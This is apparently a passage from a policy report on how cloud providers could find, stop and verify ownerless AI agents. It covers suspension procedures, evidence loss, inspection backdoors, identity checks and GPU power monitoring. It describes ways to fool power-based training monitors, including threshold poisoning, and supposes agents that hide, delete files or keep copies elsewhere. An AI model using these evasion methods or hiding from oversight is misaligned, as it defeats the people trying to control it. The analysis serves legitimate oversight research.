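The last row assumes that owners of AI agents answer as often as everyone else. On these numbers, verification removes more false alarms than inspection does, and it works on a host that no operator can enter. But a provider that can only verify still has 40 owned accounts to decide about, while one that can do both has four. The result also depends heavily on how many owners answer. If only 800 of the 1,000 replied, 200 would remain under suspicion, and inspection would have removed more false alarms.

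Verification addresses ownership directly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes checks called "Know Your Agent", modelled on banks' "Know Your Customer" checks. A firm would find out which legal person ultimately stands behind an agent, what the agent can do, which accounts it controls and how much it may spend. The firm would also want evidence linking the agent's actions to someone's instructions, and a named human owner who can pause it.

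If AWS had collected those answers when the eight-GPU account opened, the investigator would have a person to call. But the answers could be out of date, since a check at sign-up cannot show that the owner is still alive a year later. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls for continued monitoring, though mainly because agents change their tools and models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the objection that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules.

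### Stopping a machine without seeing inside it

An operator who cannot read an instance can still switch it off. The command only has to identify the instance, and the Nitro Controller and the hypervisor then shut it down without exposing its memory to anyone. AWS can also block the instance's network traffic without decrypting it, because all of it passes through hardware that AWS runs.

When AWS receives a complaint, it usually starts by sending an abuse notice to the account's main contact, and to a security contact if the customer has named one. For its largest customers, it also alerts the AWS employees who look after the account. If the customer doesn't respond within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources involved or suspend the account. The customer can ask for more time or dispute the complaint. Google also sends warnings, but it may suspend a project without warning in a security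 emergency. It aims to answer appeals within two business days.

A reply does not prove that the account has an owner. AWS asks the customer to explain how they stopped the abuse, and Google asks a wrongly accused customer for a business justification, but a language model could write either in seconds. The investigator would learn more by calling the company that pays the bill, using a phone number from an independent source.

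Blocking the instance's outgoing connections is a useful compromise because it would prevent the machine from attacking anyone or making payments while leaving the program running. Since the eight-GPU instance probably holds its own model, an agent there could keep working and might delete its files. An agent that relied on another company's model would stop almost immediately.

Stopping the machine is more final, but it isn't instantaneous. According to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*, the default method sends the operating system a signal like the press of a power button. The operating system then closes its programs, and AWS forces the machine off if this takes more than a few minutes. A program could save or delete files in that time. If the customer has put the instance in an Auto Scaling group, which automatically replaces failed machines, the group would treat the stopped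 instance as failed and replace it. The investigator would therefore have to restrict the account as well as the machine.

None of this reaches machines outside AWS. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the main weakness of providers' metadata, since each company has records only of its own customers. If the agent had a second copy with another provider, AWS might stop one copy and never learn of the other.

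AWS would be right to stop a machine that is attacking other people whether or not it has an owner, so it does not need to establish ownership first. Ownership matters most when an account has done no visible harm, which is also when there is the least evidence.

### What evidence survives

Stopping an instance can destroy evidence that an investigator wants to keep. AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes* explains that a stop cryptographically erases every block on the drives inside the host, while a reboot leaves the data intact. EBS volumes survive a stop.

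| Action | Memory | Drives inside the host | EBS volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the network | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reboot | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Hibernate | Saved to the main EBS volume | Erased | Kept |
| Stop | Lost | Erased | Kept |
| Terminate (delete the instance) | Lost | Erased | Main volume usually deleted, others depend on settings |

Blocking the network preserves the most evidence, although the program can still alter its own data. It is also expensive, because eight GPUs remain occupied. Hibernation saves the memory, but AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* says the instance's own operating system performs it after a signal from AWS, so it depends on software that the suspect controls. Not every instance is set up for it, either.

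Terminating the instance is the worst choice for an investigation because it might delete the agent's records through a setting that nobody had thought about. According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, termination deletes the main EBS volume by default if the customer attached that volume at launch. Other volumes attached at launch survive by default if the customer launched the instance through AWS's website, but not through its command-line tool.

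AWS could save an encrypted volume, but would still need the account's authorisation to decrypt it. Its operators could not have read the memory either, so they lose less by erasing it than an investigator on a traditional host would. The loss falls on anyone who might have been able to investigate later, such as an executor or a liquidator who takes control of the account after six months. They could authorise AWS to decrypt the saved volumes and might find out what the agent had done, but they could not recover what was in the GPUs.

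Keeping the volumes is therefore worthwhile, and much cheaper than keeping the instance running. Billing records, network records and logs of the account's calls to AWS services are stored outside the instance, so stopping it does not erase them.

The contract also affects whether the customer's content is preserved. If AWS ends an agreement with 30 days' notice and no stated cause, it promises not to remove the content for another 30 days. It makes no such promise when it ends an agreement for cause. AWS could still choose to keep the content, but a customer who had merely failed to answer in time could not require it to.

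### What a mistake costs the customer

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the resulting outage, which lasted about eight hours, from Railway's side. Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes of the first failures, but the machines remained off, and Railway's disks and network each had to recover separately. The outage spread to software that Railway ran on AWS and on its own hardware, because the system that directed traffic there depended on Google.

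The suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google had not warned Railway. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway had three million users and that Google had not publicly explained the decision. If one of the 40 unverified accounts in the invented example belonged to a company like Railway, wrongly suspending it could do more harm than leaving several quiet agents running.

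Railway at least had an account manager at Google to call. The software developer Abdelkader Boudih had a harder time with AWS, as he tells it in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025). A third party had been paying his bill of about $200 a month and then disappeared. AWS asked him to verify the account within five days, but the first request landed in his email program's promotions folder, as he explains in *AWS Restored My Account*, and he missed the deadline. When he later sent his documents, AWS rejected one as unreadable and closed the account. Little activity, a vanished payer and an unanswered message are much like the signs a rule for detecting ownerless agents would use, but this account still had an owner.

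AWS told Boudih that it had terminated his resources. It restored his account about two weeks after closing it, once an employee who had read his complaint had intervened. He found that his instances had only been stopped. His database was gone, but AWS had a backup. In the meantime, a call centre with 60 workers had suffered water damage and could not use the backups he held for it, because the encryption keys were on one of the stopped instances. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned*, AWS said that it routinely suspends accounts that fail verification, but did not explain why it had moved so quickly to termination. Boudih's case suggests that a provider should treat a customer's silence as weak evidence that a workload has no owner, and keep its decisions reversible for as long as it can.

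Experienced providers still make such errors. In November 2026, Google admitted that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had wrongly suspended a developer's personal account (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google responded by letting more people recover their accounts by text message.

The customer bears most of the loss from a suspension. AWS's Customer Agreement excludes liability for unavailable services, except for outage credits, which suspended customers don't get. Suppose the eight-GPU account belongs to a researcher who has gone on holiday while a model trains. If the researcher had saved the results only on the drives inside the host, stopping the instance would erase all 5,760 GPU-hours of work.

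Since nobody has complained about that account, AWS could write to every contact and to whoever pays the bill, and allow weeks instead of 24 hours for a reply. If nobody answers, it could block the instance's outgoing connections before it stops anything. System administrators sometimes do this with a server whose owner they can't find, and call it a "scream test", because the owner tends to get in touch once something breaks. The block would hurt a customer who depended on the machine, but AWS could undo it in moments. A complaint about the block might also tell AWS more than a reply to an email would, because a program on that instance could no longer send one, so it would have to come from somewhere else, quite possibly from a person.

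## Should providers be able to look inside, or can workloads be checked another way?

A provider can stop a machine that it cannot read, so the argument for letting its staff look inside usually rests on early warning. A few cloud companies rent out much of the computing that advanced AI needs, and they might notice a dangerous system before it does harm. Opponents reply that intruders could also use any access built for staff. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the best-known proposals for using providers as a checkpoint do not depend on reading customers' content.

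### Providers as a checkpoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how cloud providers could help governments oversee AI development. Developers of the most advanced models need tens of thousands of AI chips and often rent them, so a government that wants to know who is training such a model can ask a small number of providers. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments by keeping records, checking identities and turning people away.

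Heim and colleagues give providers four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They rated keeping records and suspending accounts as highly feasible with the tools of 2024. Providers could probably use billing and technical records, most of which they already held, to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much computing a job had used.

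Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not yet do two tasks without seeing the customer's code or data. One was checking the details of a workload, such as which data had trained a model. The other was acting against a particular model because of how it behaved, such as a "computer worm-like AI system". An ownerless AI agent that copied itself would fit that description well, so the second task matters most here.

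*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes a stronger position but still relies on metadata. It calls for laws that would make AWS, Microsoft and Google verify every customer who uses more than a set amount of computing, log all use under the verified identity, report suspicious activity, and refuse large customers who stay unverified. Regulators would inspect the providers' records.

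*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, finds broad agreement that such checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient. One writer it discusses, Alexander, argues that capable open-weight models have made them partly obsolete, because people can run these models in many places besides the large clouds. The review also finds the privacy problem more serious for inference than for training, since monitoring individual queries shows a provider what people asked, whereas monitoring a training run shows it information about a developer's project.

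Both points count against using a checkpoint to find ownerless agents, which would mostly run inference and might well use an open-weight model. The best reply is that an open-weight model still has to run on a machine. If the large providers refused such agents, they would have to use smaller hosts, whose owners can often read everything on the machine.

### The case against a way in

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, told the US Commerce Department that providers have no way to monitor what customers run. It said they probably also lack the expertise to judge an AI model even if they could see it. The group was opposing a regulation, so it had a reason to play down its members' abilities. But Heim and colleagues, who favour regulation, also found that providers typically cannot inspect code and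 data, by design.

Civil-liberties groups object to access itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, holds that nobody can build a back door that admits only well-meaning people. On a cloud host, a back door would also put at risk every ordinary customer, such as a dental practice, that has done nothing to attract suspicion.

They would also include AI developers. Someone who copies a model's weights from a rented machine can run the model without its developer being able to monitor or withdraw it. Theft is one route to the uncontrolled copies that a checkpoint is meant to catch. Heim and colleagues put protection against theft first among the provider's jobs, and they judged ordinary cloud security almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state. A tool that let staff read the memory of any host would make theft harder to prevent.

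Isolation protects a stolen copy of a model as well as the original, since a thief who loads stolen weights onto a Nitro instance gets the same privacy as the company that trained them. A supporter of inspection could cite this as a reason to let providers look inside. But to find the stolen copy, a provider would have to search the memory of a great many innocent customers, including rival developers, and the search would find nothing if the thief used their own hardware.

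One compromise is automated monitoring of content for a targeted group of customers, with technical protections for their privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* discusses this option but suggests that monitoring on the necessary scale would probably not be legally or commercially viable.

### An inspection path with several keyholders

A more careful design would include a way in but require several parties to approve its use. Suppose a provider added a command to its hosts that copied an instance's memory to a sealed store. A host would run the command only if the request carried digital signatures from the provider, a judge and an independent body. Each request would name a single instance and expire after a day, and the provider would have to publish a record of it later. An employee or hacker who stole only one key could not use the command.

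Requiring more signatures reduces risk only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one of three keys, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing all three is then one in a million. But the attacker needs no keys if the code that checks signatures or copies memory has an exploitable flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is one in a thousand, the total risk is about 1,001 in a million, nearly all of it from the flaw. A fourth keyholder would change almost nothing, because the access path itself creates a risk that approvals don't remove.

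*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the classic version of this objection. Written by fifteen specialists in computer security or policy, it responded to officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted communications. The paper argued on technical grounds that guaranteed access would reverse good practice, such as deleting each key soon after use so that a later theft cannot unlock old messages. It would also make systems more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws. Finally, it would concentrate the means of access in a few places, which attackers would target.

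Of the complaints, the one about old keys applies least to inspecting a running instance, because the inspector reads memory in its current state and does not need anyone to have kept old keys. It applies in full to a confidential virtual machine, because the processor would have to give somebody else a way to decrypt memory that only the processor can decrypt now.

The complaint about complexity applies strongly. On AWS's newest hosts, the new command would have to go into the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS kept small in order to verify it. Google's memory scanner is only a partial counterexample, because it does not give a third party a copy of the memory.

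Having so much sensitive data behind one point of access is a worse problem in the cloud than in messaging, because a single command on a cloud host could expose medical records, a bank's keys and the weights of an AI model, rather than just messages.

Telephone networks are a precedent for built-in access. US law has long required phone companies to build in a means of wiretapping, and later extended the requirement to internet providers. Reason (2024) reports that hackers backed by China, known as Salt Typhoon, apparently used this access to get into American networks in 2024. It also cites the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who pointed out in 2015 that virtually every phone switch sold anywhere has the wiretapping function because the American market is so large. An inspection command built into a large provider's hypervisor would spread in the same way, because the provider runs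 that hypervisor in data centres all over the world.

Other governments would then want keys too. Abelson and colleagues warned that nobody had worked out how to govern an access system deployed worldwide, or how to make it respect human rights and the rule of law. A provider could hardly give an American judge a key to hosts in Frankfurt and refuse one to a German judge, and it would face the same request from governments with much weaker courts.

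The case for inspection is weaker still because a provider can disconnect a suspect machine within moments, whereas police who cannot read a suspect's messages may have no other way to stop what the suspect is planning. Inspection would tell the provider more, but often not enough to settle whether an agent has an owner, so the gain seems too small for the risk. Inspection might be worth the risk if a court wanted evidence of a planned attack, but that would be a case for inspecting criminals' machines in general.

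### Identity checks on large customers

In an identity check, a provider collects a customer's name, address, payment details and similar information before opening an account, and verifies them against documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a fuller check for customers who rent a lot of computing. It covers the firm's key personnel, its stated purpose and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it).

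No experiment shows how well identity checks work for cloud customers. In 2024 the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that there was no reliable data on which cloud services criminals used, how much harm resulted, or how far identity checks would reduce it. The closest thing to an independent assessment is a 2023 report by the US President's telecommunications advisers, which the coalition quotes as concluding that checking foreign customers' identities would be unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors. Heim and colleagues were more hopeful about a rigorous process aimed only at large customers, though they warned that customers can falsify much of the information that providers now collect.

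Estimates of the cost differ widely. The Commerce Department expected a check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition countered with a 2022 survey of banks, which reported $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days for each review. For a provider with a million accounts, the total would be $39 million by the first estimate and at least $500 million by the second. The bank figures are probably too high for a small cloud customer, since banks have to examine complicated businesses, but $39 would not pay for much investigation of who is behind a shell company.

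The coalition also pointed out that a rule for foreign customers ends up covering every customer, because the provider has to identify all of them to know which are foreign.

Among the checks that do not read content, only this one concerns ownership. It would still miss many ownerless agents if it applied only to large customers, because an agent may need only a cheap instance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several others. A lower threshold would catch more agents, but it would also require small customers, such as the dental practice, to provide incorporation papers.

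The law or the provider's terms could require every account above a certain size to have a named person who confirms responsibility for it once or twice a year. An account without such a person would be in breach, whatever it was running, so the provider would not have to prove that nobody was responsible for it, which an identity check cannot do. The rule would still sometimes penalise owners who had missed the request to confirm.

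### Recognising a workload from its power use

A GPU draws current in a pattern that depends on its work, and the pattern for training is especially distinctive. To learn from text, a model first processes it (the forward pass) and then works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), which takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore needs about three times the energy of inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a customer who wants to hide training can change when they use this energy but cannot avoid using it.

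The researchers also tested how well customers could hide training. They considered two kinds of evader, one of which is a cloud tenant who controls the software on rented GPUs but not the host. In each of five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and retrained their classifier on them, covering 20 families of disguise in all. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier. It judged windows of five seconds or longer, so one trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two windows, filling only 40% of each. Tricks of this sort escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the others. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

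Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured current with a probe outside the GPU, tested four ways of disguising training. Their classifier caught each of the first three at least 99% of the time without having been trained on that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with occasional training of a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for a brief dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even someone who evaded detection would have to pay for more hours of computing.

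*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most careful experiment so far. It checks work against a declaration rather than training a classifier to recognize forbidden work. The party using the GPU declares its work, an inspector records the current while the GPU does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm when the current looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200. The declared work was running a small language model, which alternately read prompts, generated text and sat idle. A statistical model trained on this work scored how unusual each five-second window was. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. The alarm went off when three out of five successive windows exceeded the threshold.

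Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training inside the declared work, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work with no hidden training. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but if that rate held, a provider with 10,000 GPUs would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The result depends on the quality of the recordings, as the table shows.

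| Work the model learned from | Work that set the alarm level | Hidden training | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, generating text, idle | Generating text, idle | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm |
| Generating text | Generating text | Alarm already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No false alarms |

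In the last case, the model had not learned from idle time, so it scored idle periods as highly unusual. Those scores raised the alarm threshold until training workloads no longer exceeded it. The inspector would see no alarm and assume that all was well.

A dishonest customer could cause the same failure on purpose by running some training while the inspector records the windows that set the alarm level. Adding 18 windows of training to the original 340 was enough to completely hide training that used one of the disguises. The rule sets the alarm level so that 5% of the windows score above it. The 18 added windows are just over 5% of the enlarged set of 358, so the level ends up among the scores for training. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because the monitor would still catch more than 99% of it.

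Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and nobody has shown that the method works on an eight-GPU server with a model thousands of times larger. Measurements of a whole building are cruder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector on simulated power records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that several apparently unrelated cloud customers could be one actor who has split up a large job.

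None of this would show that an agent lacks an owner. These methods are designed to detect training, which most ownerless agents would probably not be doing. A provider could use Kimpson's method to notice that a machine's behaviour had changed, which would be useful if an agent declared as a translation service began training a successor. But the method might also flag a customer who had installed new software, and it would miss an agent that kept doing the same work after its owner died.

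### Proving one fact and keeping the rest private

Attestation lets a machine prove what software it has started, and a customer could also use it to prove a specific fact about a workload without revealing the underlying data. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's model has passed a safety test. The company and the regulator agree on a small checking program, which the company runs in a confidential virtual machine. The program computes a fingerprint of the private weights and compares it with a list of approved models. It outputs only "yes" or "no", so the regulator never sees the weights. The processor signs a report showing that the agreed program ran unaltered and produced that answer.

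*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use such techniques to show that they had used or avoided particular data, or had run particular tests on a model. Heim and colleagues also hoped this approach could get around the limits on what providers can see, but said that it needed more research.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies the idea to agents. In its example, a company whose agents analyse private financial transactions in the cloud wants to verify which model an agent uses, which tools it calls and which other agents it works with, without revealing any of this to the provider. The paper also requires that someone supervise an agent's actions and that others can attribute them to a source. These requirements come closer to establishing ownership than any power measurement could, but they are meant to let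 a company trust its own agents, and the provider would be among the parties kept out.

Attestation has no error rate like a classifier's, because a signature is either valid or not. It fails when someone forges the signature, as TEE.fail demonstrated, or when the agreed program checks the wrong thing.

Choosing what to check as evidence of ownership is difficult. A checking program could confirm that an agent had received an instruction in the past week signed with a named person's key. That would be good evidence of an owner if the key were in a device that the person has to touch, but otherwise the agent might hold the key itself. It might be more useful to confirm that the agent's software contains a working stop command controlled by a particular person's key. The provider would then know that someone could stop the agent, though not whether that person was paying attention.

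Any such proof also needs the customer's cooperation. An agent in hiding would not offer one, and it would then look like the many customers who had never set up attestation. A provider could require the proof from anyone renting large machines, but honest customers would then have to rebuild their systems around it, and most of them would find it simpler to answer a phone call from the provider.

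### What US law requires in late 2026

The United States, home of the three largest providers, has no general duty in force for providers to identify their cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition opposed. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Trump removed part of its legal basis in January 2025 when he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. Providers do have older duties about particular kinds of content, such as child sexual abuse material.

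Export law has recently gone further by restricting some remote access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that US officials said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited this practice with a new rule, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on chip sales.

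Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or transfers them abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence.

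To comply, data-centre companies will have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, which is much of what the identity check in the 2024 proposal was meant to establish. But the threshold is high, at 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of the chips' combined speed), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A machine with eight H100s reaches about 1% of that threshold. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and an agent that no company owns has no headquarters.

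Congress may add to these powers through the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to restricted chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Supporters include the advocacy group ARI, whose *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) calls the bill urgently needed. The policy institute IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

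The bill would leave BIS to decide which chips, uses and countries to cover. It defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" over a network, and an AI agent with no owner would presumably not count as one. BIS could use the new law to require providers to learn more about their customers, but a provider could comply fully and still rent a small machine to an ownerless agent.
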